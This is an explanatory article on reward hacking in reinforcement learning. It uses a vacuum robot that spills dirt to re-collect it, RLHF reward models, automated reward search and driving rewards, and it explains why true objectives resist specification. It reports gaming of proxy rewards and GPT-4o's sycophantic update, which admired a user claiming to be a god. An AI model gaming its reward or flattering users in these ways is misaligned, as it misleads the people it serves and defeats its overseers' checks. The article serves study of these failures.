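# Retuning a reward signal to match the true objective, and why that objective is often unknown

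## What is a reward signal, and how can it differ from the true objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores what it did with a number called the reward signal, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Researchers developed the method on control problems and games, and from 2019 they applied a version of it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

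The true objective is what the people who run the training want from the system, such as a clean floor or a useful answer, and the reward signal should express it. This can be done in chess, where *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, assigns a reward of 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to the rest. The reward needs no term for the queen, because a player values her only as a means to winning. Few tasks are this simple. When the reward and the objective differ, the obvious remedy is retuning, which means changing the reward signal so that optimising it leads to behaviour that is good by the true objective. Retuning requires somebody to know the objective well enough to check the reward against it.

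### A robot paid by the item

The standard illustration comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence. They imagine a vacuuming machine whose makers measure success by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever machine, they remark in a footnote, would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. In the University of Washington's course slides *Agents* (2022), the machine repeatedly dumps dirt and cleans it up.

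Suppose a robot works in a single room. At each time step, the room is in one of two states, dirty or clean, and the robot can take one of three actions: collect, spill or wait. Collecting makes a dirty room clean, spilling makes a clean room dirty, and waiting changes nothing. The room starts dirty. The robot earns 1 point whenever it collects, but its owner wants a clean floor. We can write the owner's goal as a reward function too, with 1 point for every step that begins with the floor clean and 0 for every other step.

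A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. The rule may also give probabilities, such as waiting nine times out of ten. Three policies matter here. The tidy policy collects when the room is dirty and waits when it is clean. The looping policy collects when the room is dirty and spills when it is clean. The idle policy always waits.

To compare policies we add up their rewards, usually with a discount on later ones. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The total is the return:

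G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. If chance affects the outcome, the average of the sum over all possible outcomes is the expected return, written J(π) for a policy π. J* is the highest expected return that any policy can reach. The regret of π is J* − J(π), with both terms computed from the true objective. It measures how much the owner loses because the robot follows π instead of the best policy. With γ = 0.9, the results for the three policies are as follows.

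| Policy | Return, paid for dirt collected | Return, by clean floor | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| Looping | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.26 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |

The tidy robot collects dirt once and earns a single point, while its owner has a clean floor from the second step onwards (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which sums to 9). The looping robot earns a point at every other step, and the floor is clean only on the steps between. No policy collects more dirt than the looping one, so a training procedure that works correctly will produce that policy.

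### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The points for dirt are a proxy reward, a reward signal that stands in for the true objective because nobody can compute or observe that objective directly. Russell and Norvig explain in the same footnote that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but weighing the dirt is easier. Rewarding the robot for a floor that looks clean doesn't help much either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot can confirm the state of an office only through imperfect sensors, and that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes.

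Designers seldom choose a proxy arbitrarily. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one in the situations that some ordinary starting policy encounters, and adds that optimisation can break the correlation. As long as our robot only waits or tidies, more dirt collected means a cleaner floor, and an owner who watched a hundred such robots would find the measure excellent. The correlation breaks when the robot starts spilling dirt.

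Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true objective. This definition doesn't specify how badly. The looping robot, for example, has a regret of 4.26, but its owner is still better off with it than with the idle robot. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this point about the formal literature: knowing that a proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order does not tell us whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

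Some differences between a proxy and the objective are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show this with another cleaning robot, which chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen never ranks a choice of rooms above one the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values twice as much. A proxy can also omit differences in value between rooms. Giving a reward of 1 for every room is safe when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen. Whether an omission matters therefore depends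 on the true values, which the designer may not know. Harmless cases are also rarer than this example suggests, since Skalse and colleagues prove that they almost entirely disappear when the robot can choose any policy, including randomized ones.

Reward hacking is common in practice, but not universal. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found it in five of nine settings. In some of the published training runs, the proxy and the true reward rise together for a while, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

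The dirt-collecting robot's reward is easy to repair. The Washington slides raise the possibility of a penalty for dumping dirt. Here any penalty above 0.9 points per spill is enough, because a spill lets the robot earn one point a step later, which is discounted to 0.9 points at the time of the spill. But we could work this out only because we had written down the owner's objective and knew everything that could happen in the room.

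### Two separate gaps

Training does not guarantee that the robot will maximise its reward, as it has so far. The reward signal is part of the training procedure, which produces a policy that need not contain any representation of the reward. Russell and Norvig observe that someone applies the performance measure from outside the agent's program, and that a program can do well without explicit knowledge of the measure.

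Suppose the owner corrects the reward so that it depends on whether the floor is actually clean, but in every training room the dirt happens to be under the window. A robot that learns to clean under windows will get the full reward in training. In a room with dirt by the door, it will still scrub the clean floor under the window. The reward was correct, but the robot learned to pursue a different goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* treats it as a different problem from reward hacking.

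The true objective, the reward signal, and whatever the trained system comes to pursue are thus distinct. The reward can differ from the true objective, and the system can come to pursue something other than the reward. Amodei and colleagues drew a similar line when they sorted accidents by cause. In some accidents, the designer specifies the wrong objective, and maximising it does harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. In others, the objective is right, but the system makes bad decisions because it had too little training data, the data were poorly chosen, or the model was not expressive enough. They add an intermediate case, in which the designer can evaluate the true objective but doing so often is impractical. For example, a person might need hours to inspect an office properly, so training has to rely on a quick look for visible dirt.

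Retuning addresses the gap between the objective and the reward, but it does not guarantee anything about the gap between the reward and the trained system, and success with one can hide failure with the other. A robot that never tries spilling during training will behave well under a faulty reward, and its owner may conclude that the reward is sound. A better search then finds the loop of spilling and cleaning up. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar case with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running animal used as a standard test. Improved optimisation found a cartwheeling gait that exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

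### Learning a reward from comparisons

It is at least possible to count dirt, but no one has a formula for how helpful or tactful a chatbot's answer is. People can, however, look at two answers and pick the better one, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes is often easier and more reliable than giving numerical marks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns these choices into a reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's modern form to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who asked people to choose between short clips of a program playing Atari games.

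In this procedure, people first compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a score r, so that the scores predict these choices. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward signal. A complete answer usually counts as a single action, so there are no later rewards to discount.

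The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula gives 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if they differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 95% if they differ by 3. The model allows for people who disagree or make mistakes, and it assigns a higher probability to mistakes when the two answers have close scores.

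Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its average penalty over all the comparisons. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model scores answer A one point above answer B, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, when the person chose A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, when the person chose B. The reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes how developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT inherited, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

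A reward model's predictions about comparisons depend only on the differences between its scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Researchers can test whether the model predicts comparisons outside its training data, but they cannot read its scores as amounts of quality. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people do, has a harder version of this ambiguity.

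A learned reward is still a proxy, and a policy can exploit it. In one of the 2017 experiments, the policy played Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top of the ladder and got stuck there. Van Roy argues that people choose with the future in mind, so they prefer a clip that ends nearer the key, and the fitted reward then treats the position on the ladder as valuable in itself. He also presents a three-state model in which even a slight error of this kind can produce the worst possible policy by the true reward, provided that the real goal is very valuable and the agent can reach it only rarely.

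With chatbots, the reward signal can also differ from the true objective because, as Lambert stresses, the method assumes that paid labellers in a controlled setting want the same things as eventual users. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's chat model, made it extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", it answered with admiration. Lambert suggests that preference data can reinforce such behaviour by giving too much weight to support and too little to accuracy. This is plausible, but the episode alone does not establish the cause.

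In 2025 and 2026, developers have trained language models on a mixture of rewards. Reward models score qualities such as tone and helpfulness, while in mathematics and programming, automatic checks compare a final answer with a known solution or run a set of tests. Developers also write some rewards by hand, ranging from terms for length or style to rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria that another language model scores and combines into one number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes.

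All of these are proxies, though some are harder to exploit than others. An automatic test returns the same verdict every time and, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". It still detects only the faults its author thought to test for. Rubrics are easier to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, while judges without the rubric preferred the original.

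## What must be known before a reward can be retuned?

For most tasks, nobody can write down the objective as we did for the cleaning robot. Engineers have a similar problem when they tune a machine to a structure whose natural frequency they don't know, and they usually solve it. The comparison helps to separate knowing a target in advance from recognising it once you have reached it. It is only an illustration, not an established theory of alignment, and its equations do not carry over to rewards.

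### A driven oscillator

With little friction, a mass m hung on a spring of stiffness k, pulled down and released, bobs at very nearly its natural frequency of √(k/m) radians per second. For a 2 kg mass on a spring of 800 newtons per metre, that is 20 radians per second, or just over three cycles per second.

Now push the mass with a force that rises and falls at a frequency of our choosing. After the first irregular movements die away, the mass swings at the frequency of the pushes, but the size of the swing depends on how close that frequency is to the natural one. Open Educational Resources' *Forced Vibrations of Damped Single Degree of Freedom Systems*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, derives the size from Newton's second law by balancing the push against inertia, friction and the pull of the spring. Dividing the result by the distance that a steady push of the same strength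 would stretch the spring gives the amplification:

A = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2zr)²)

Here r is the driving frequency divided by the natural frequency. The damping ratio z is the friction as a fraction of the minimum that would prevent the mass from oscillating. When r = 1, the inertial and spring forces cancel and only friction opposes the push, so the amplification is 1/(2z).

| Driving frequency ÷ natural frequency | Amplification, z = 0.05 | Amplification, z = 0.2 |
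|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 4.76 | 2.46 |
| 1.0 | 10.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.1 | 4.22 | 2.05 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Suppose the steady push would stretch our spring by 1 cm. With z = 0.05, the same push applied at the natural frequency swings the mass 10 cm to each side, but at a frequency 10% too low the swing is 4.8 cm, less than half as large. With z = 0.2, the same error reduces the swing by less than 2%. So how accurately the engineer must know the target depends on z, a second property of the system that may also be unknown.

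### How engineers find an unknown frequency

An engineer who knows a bridge's stiffness and mass can calculate its natural frequency. Nobody can determine those two values just by looking at the bridge, but there are several ways to find the frequency by experiment.

The most direct way to find a structure's natural frequency is a sweep. The engineer attaches a shaker to the structure, raises the driving frequency step by step, and records how far the structure moves at each step. The movement is largest near the natural frequency. A quicker way is to strike the structure with a hammer and record the vibration. The time between peaks gives the frequency, and the rate at which the peaks shrink gives the damping. If the damping ratio z is 0.05, each peak is about 73% as high as the one before.

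Some structures are too large to shake or can't be taken out of service, so engineers use output-only methods, which work from the vibrations caused by wind, traffic or machinery. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey recorded tall buildings and bridges this way in the 1930s, according to *Dynamic parameters of structures extracted from ambient vibration measurements* (2007). But engineers preferred forced tests until the late 1990s because the analysis was more accurate, then turned to ambient recordings because they were cheap. The simplest output-only method is to plot the vibration's power at each frequency and pick the peaks, according to *Output-only Modal Identification of beams with different boundary condition* (2023).

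Without a known input, the engineer has to assume something about it. The usual assumption is white noise, which pushes equally hard at every frequency, so that any peak in the record must come from the structure. If a fan in the basement hums at five cycles per second, the record will have a peak there too, and an engineer who trusts the assumption will attribute it to the building. (Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption of the same kind, about how their choices follow from their aims.)

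Civera, Dessena and colleagues (2026), in *International Space Station operational modal analysis via iterative pole relocation*, had to work this way because the structure they analysed was already in orbit. They first tested their algorithm on a simulated beam whose frequencies they could calculate, and it recovered them well even from noisy data. They then applied it to accelerometer recordings from the station, where the correct answers were unknown. They accepted a vibration as real if it appeared repeatedly and made physical sense. One established method gave comparable results, but another, an industrial standard, missed most of the vibrations.

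All these methods work because the engineer can measure the response without knowing the natural frequency. An accelerometer gives the same reading whatever the engineer believes about the structure, and the engineer can recognise a peak without knowing beforehand where it would be.

### Tuning a reward by trial

Developers can tune rewards in much the same way. Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed in 2009 to separate the reward that an agent learns to increase from its fitness, the standard by which the designer judges the agent afterwards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for automating this work, gives their problem as follows:

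R* = the reward R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R))

A(R) is the policy that training produces under reward R, and F is the fitness of that policy. The definition is still in use, for example in *MLREF* (2026). Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward with something close to a sweep. They listed candidate rewards, which assigned values to combinations of features such as an agent's hunger and thirst, trained an agent under each one, and kept the reward whose agent accumulated the most fitness.

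Newer methods let a language model write the candidates as short programs. In one run of Eureka, a method published in 2024, the model wrote eight rewards for making a simulated robot arm press a button. Eureka trained a policy under each. The best policy succeeded in 89% of its attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward, gave the model a record of how the values of its parts had changed during training, and asked for a revision. Nobody had to know the right reward beforehand. In the definition used by *STRIDE* (2025), the designer has no direct access to the true reward and can only submit a policy and receive a score.

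The winning reward doesn't have to resemble the true objective either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between each round's best reward and the one supplied with the environment, which the language model had not seen. Over five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance rose slightly, and rewards closer to the supplied one did not produce better policies. A search can therefore improve a policy without recovering the formula behind the score. The supplied reward is itself a designer's proxy, though, so these distances don't show how close the search came to anyone's real aims.

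So the owner of a robot can do without a written objective as long as somebody can tell whether the robot has met it. This is easy in the button task, because the simulator registers whether the arm has pressed the button, but often no such check is available. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, set out to train a driver for a racing video game from an instruction to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. They assumed that they would have no fitness function to score success during the search. They argue that success may be too vague or too complex to define as a number, that scores from expert judges may cost too much, and that designing the fitness function may be no easier than designing the reward.

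Their system replaced the missing score with judgements. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, the system trained agents under five of them, and a model that can interpret video compared the agents in pairs. One of the researchers then watched the winning agent and wrote comments for the next round. The researchers ran the whole search ten times, and all ten final agents stayed within set limits on collisions and time off the track. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten did. The experiment is small and a single person gave the feedback, but the difference is large. The limits were a stand-in for sportsmanship, based on the record of an existing agent, GT Sophy. Experts had refined that agent's reward over a long period.

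Other work has taken the score from different sources. *REvolve* (2024) derived the fitness of simulated drivers from human evaluations of their driving. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) generates its own measures of success from a task description, without a human defining them. This saves labour, but the reward and the standard for judging it then come from the same text. If the description omits the requirement that a robot avoid damaging furniture, both will probably omit it too.

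### What retuning needs

Whether the thing to be tuned is a shaker or a reward, the person tuning it needs four things:

1. an estimate of the target, to know where to begin;
2. a gauge of the mismatch, to tell whether a change has helped;
3. a means of changing the setting, or here the reward;
4. a rule for stopping.

The estimate can be rough if the gauge is good. An engineer who expects a footbridge to vibrate at between one and five cycles per second can sweep that range. For a reward, the estimate is usually a sentence or two describing the task, and the search can make a lot of progress from that. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* limited Eureka to 16 candidate rewards and compared a single round of 16 with several smaller rounds. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, the number of rounds made no difference. On three of the harder tasks, the single round did worst, so feedback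 between rounds helped there. Even the single round needed a gauge to pick the best of the 16 candidates.

Meeting the other requirements can't make up for a poor measure of the true objective. In the same work, two of the researchers watched video clips of trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for the robot arm (0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). Two raters from the research team are a small sample, and part of the disagreement comes from the limits of video, which doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. But the scores were also flawed. One policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. Nine policies for walking or crawling earned over 75% of the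 available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote programs by hand that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards. Other research proposes measures of the mismatch between a reward and the true objective, but these also need something to compare the reward with.

The third requirement is easy to meet in a narrow sense, since anyone can edit a reward program. But each edit takes effect only after more training, which requires a lot of time and computing power. A production version of GT Sophy takes about ten days to train on one data-centre processor and a dozen PlayStations. Ma and colleagues therefore gave each candidate a fifth of the usual training during the search, so the agents they judged had probably not finished learning. Such a search could miss a fault that appears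 only after longer training. The edits may also be too small. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that later rounds bring diminishing returns because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and the revisions mostly adjust the weights. Changing the weights will not make a robot careful if the sum has no term for force. Practical repair methods differ mainly in what they let the developer change.

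In a sweep, the engineer stops once the response has risen and fallen again. Reward searches commonly stop when the budget runs out, which was after five rounds of eight candidates in the main comparison of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. A developer could instead stop when the score levels off, but that rule is only as reliable as the score. In Pan and colleagues' runs, the proxy kept rising while the true reward collapsed, so someone watching only the proxy would have seen no reason to stop.

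### Where the comparison fails

A natural frequency is a single number, so an engineer can try twenty values in an afternoon. Even the cleaning robot's reward has six numbers, one for each action in each of two states, and a reward for a racing driver combines many terms. Trying every combination of twenty settings for each of ten weights would take about ten trillion training runs. Language models help by proposing plausible candidates, but the search then covers only those candidates.

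The response of a simple oscillator also climbs steadily towards its peak, so a setting close to the right one partly works. Adjusting a reward often doesn't produce this gradual improvement. The cleaning robot keeps following the same looping policy until the penalty exceeds 0.9 points per spill. An owner who tried 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.8 would see no improvement and might well conclude that penalties don't work.

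People's aims can shift while someone is measuring them. Ma and colleagues note that users may refine their idea of the best agent only by watching agents perform. They count this as a benefit of working in rounds, and it may be one, but later rounds then aim at a different target from the first.

Finally, engineers often tune to avoid resonance. NPTEL's course notes *Forced Vibration (damped, undamped)* recommend running a machine at four to five times the natural frequency, where, by the formula above, even a lightly damped structure moves less than a tenth as far as it would under a steady push. The natural frequency is a fact about the structure, and the engineer decides separately whether to match it for a large response, as a child on a swing does, or avoid it, as a footbridge designer does. When a developer retunes a reward, the unknown is what people want, and the developer has no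 separate aim for deciding what to do with that knowledge.

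## Why can the true objective not simply be written down or measured?

If developers could state exactly what people want, they could write it into the reward. If they could measure it but not state it, they could try different rewards until the measurements were good. Either approach works when a robot arm has to press a button, but for most other tasks even experts have trouble with both.

### How experts write rewards

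Most people who write rewards by hand revise them after watching the trained system, in a process much like the automated searches. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts how they had designed their latest reward, and 92% reported using trial and error.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people work on a small problem called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry after any step on which it doesn't eat, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants knew that the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. They had an hour to choose a training algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

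They could have copied the objective by giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, since all the available algorithms could learn from that reward. But 97% added hints of their own, such as points for not being thirsty, and 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Many of these faults did not show up in the easy layouts. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners.

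One participant submitted these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Each number is a sensible rating of how good it is to be in that condition. But the agent adds up its rewards over time, so the best policy under this table is to stay at the water and drink forever. It collects 0.3 at almost every step there, while a trip to distant food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated conditions this way and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

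The participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them replaced a reward that scored about 138,000 under a standard algorithm with one that scored about 1,000. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents under 5,196 rewards, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). So when a designer edits a reward and behaviour improves, the new reward may describe the task better, or it may only suit the current settings.

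The participants were mostly students, and seven were undergraduates. Professionals with more than an hour might do better. But most real tasks have more than four numbers to set, and their designers rarely know the true objective exactly.

### Rewards for driving

Driving is closer to the tasks that people care about. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. The eight research teams that told them how they had designed their rewards had all used trial and error. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits are proxies too. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

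Knox and colleagues tested the rewards by comparing two cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine of the rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

Such a reward is easy to write by accident. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses 100 points in a collision. If it crashes halfway through a one-kilometre journey, it finishes with 400 points, while a parked car finishes with none. Raising the penalty to 2,000 points makes the parked car score higher, but the new reward is still dangerous because driving beats parking for any car that averages more than 2,000 metres between crashes.

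Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even distance for the nine rewards. Even the strictest would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is also a rough estimate, though a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

A designer may want to keep the penalty low because, under a heavy one, a car that still drives badly can correctly learn that it does best by not moving, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start training from a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both methods still require the designer to supply the true value.

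That value is hard to choose because a reward combines all outcomes into a single number. Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that matter in driving, including progress, collisions, fuel, wear on the car, passenger comfort and effects on people outside. They found no research on how to measure whether a given combination serves the interests of the people affected.

### How much a proxy can leave out

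A careful designer could have caught the crash problem with a few lines of arithmetic. But Skalse and colleagues conclude that, with some exceptions, even a careful designer cannot write a simplified reward that never misleads. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable otherwise.

Their main theorem rests on a simple property of returns. Take a policy and count how often it uses each action in each state, discounting later occasions in the usual way. These totals are its visit counts, written F(s, a) for action a in state s. The expected return is each reward multiplied by its count, all added together:

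J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The looping robot, for example, has a count of 5.26 for collecting in a dirty room and 4.74 for spilling in a clean one. A reward of 1 for collecting and 0 for spilling gives it a return of 5.26, as before. The return is linear in the counts, so adding 1 to a given count always changes the return by the same amount.

A simpler robot has one state and three actions: clean the floor, clean the windows or wait. Let x be the visit count for the floor and y the count for the windows. With γ = 0.9, the three counts always add up to 10. Suppose the true value is 2x + y, but the designer forgot the windows and used x alone.

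| Policy | x | y | Proxy, x | True value, 2x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% floor, 40% windows, 20% waiting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 50% floor, 10% windows, 40% waiting | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 |

Going from the first policy to the second raises x by 1 and lowers y by 3. This raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true value by 1, so the two rewards are hackable.

The argument also applies to other rewards. A robot that can randomise its actions can adjust its probabilities to shift its counts slightly in any direction that keeps their total fixed. Each reward divides these directions into those that raise its return and those that lower it. Because returns are linear in the counts, this division is the same wherever the robot starts. Unless two rewards divide the directions identically, and therefore rank all policies in the same order, some change in policy will raise one return and lower the other.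 The exception is a reward that gives every policy the same return, which never conflicts with another reward but gives the system nothing to learn.

Skalse and colleagues prove this for any environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy that can never mislead must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best return, or only nearly deterministic ones, because these can still vary a little in every direction. So a designer who wants a complete guarantee must already know how the true objective ranks every policy. This applies to narrow tasks as well. If the owner of a dishwashing robot also cares about the children and the furniture, a reward for clean dishes is a proxy for everything the owner wants, and some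 policy will get the dishes cleaner at the expense of the owner's other aims.

One objection is that the definition is too strict, because it counts a single misranked pair as a failure even if no training run would ever go from one policy to the other. In the example, the policy with the highest proxy return cleans the floor all the time, which is also the best policy by the true value. A designer who used x and trained the robot thoroughly would therefore lose nothing. Skalse and colleagues accept the point and add that some misrankings hardly matter. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change while washing no dishes, and its reward would rank that policy too low, but nobody expects the robot to discover it.

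Another reply is that training never reaches all policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, every true reward has a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it and never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Suppose our robot can only clean the floor all the time, clean the windows all the time, or always wait. The proxy x then gives these policies returns of 10, 0 and 0, while their true values are 20, 10 and 0. The proxy gives cleaning the windows and waiting the same return, even though cleaning the windows is better, but it doesn't reverse the order of any two policies.

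The proof that a safe proxy exists starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies tie, so a designer who lacks the true reward can't use it to find one. The designer also doesn't know beforehand which policies training will reach, because that depends on the proxy, the algorithm and the length of training. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. Their theorem is compatible with that record, because it rules out a general guarantee against reward hacking but doesn't establish how often it happens.

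### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used stronger assumptions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to show when an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system begins with little of these and plenty of diversity and well-being, and then moves resources steadily towards the proxy:

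| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because small losses in diversity and well-being bring larger gains in revenue and engagement. After the second row, the further losses outweigh the further gains, but the proxy keeps rising through the last row.

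Here the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit under certain conditions. People must want more of every attribute, and the attributes must all draw on shared resources. The system must increase the proxy as far as possible. Changing the attributes far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, which tends to happen when attributes have diminishing returns. At least one attribute omitted from the proxy must also be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off without limit, however the designer chose its attributes.

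These assumptions are plausible wherever attention, money or time is scarce, but they don't fit every task. A system that stops early may do only good, and some attributes the proxy omits don't compete with the ones it includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. In the first, the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so improving a suitably chosen proxy also improves the true objective. In the second, a person regularly replaces the proxy with one that covers the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the system changes the world slowly and wastes no resources. If it may waste resources, the only safe course is to switch it off at once. The second solution doesn't require the designer to list everything that will ever matter, but somebody still has to know which attributes matter most at the time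 of each replacement.

Economists know this problem from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that contracts leave gaps because covering every case would be impossible or too expensive, or because the parties expect to learn more later. The parties may plan to renegotiate or rely on an outside adjudicator to fill the gaps. The paper argues that specifying a reward perfectly is also routinely impossible, and that designers should plan for a lasting difference between the reward and what people want.

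### Outcomes that are slow or expensive to measure

Someone who cannot write the objective down might still be able to score the results. But reinforcement learning needs many scores, soon after the behaviour being scored, which favours measures that are cheap and quick to record. In the recommendation example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that advertising revenue is straightforward to measure, diversity and the quality of engagement are costly to measure, and the well-being of a community is extremely hard to measure.

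Careful expert judgement takes too much time to use at the scale of reward-model training. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, and spending an hour on each would have taken one specialist more than 16 years of full-time work.

Official measures of driving have similar limits. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel per disengagement, meaning each time the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. People also calculate distance per collision from accident reports. Knox and colleagues observe that the two can move in opposite directions. A nervous safety driver who often takes over will lower the distance per disengagement and, by preventing accidents, raise the distance per collision, although the software hasn't changed. Each figure covers only distance and one kind of failure.

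### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, shows that a model can become sycophantic when a quick measure is added to its reward. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

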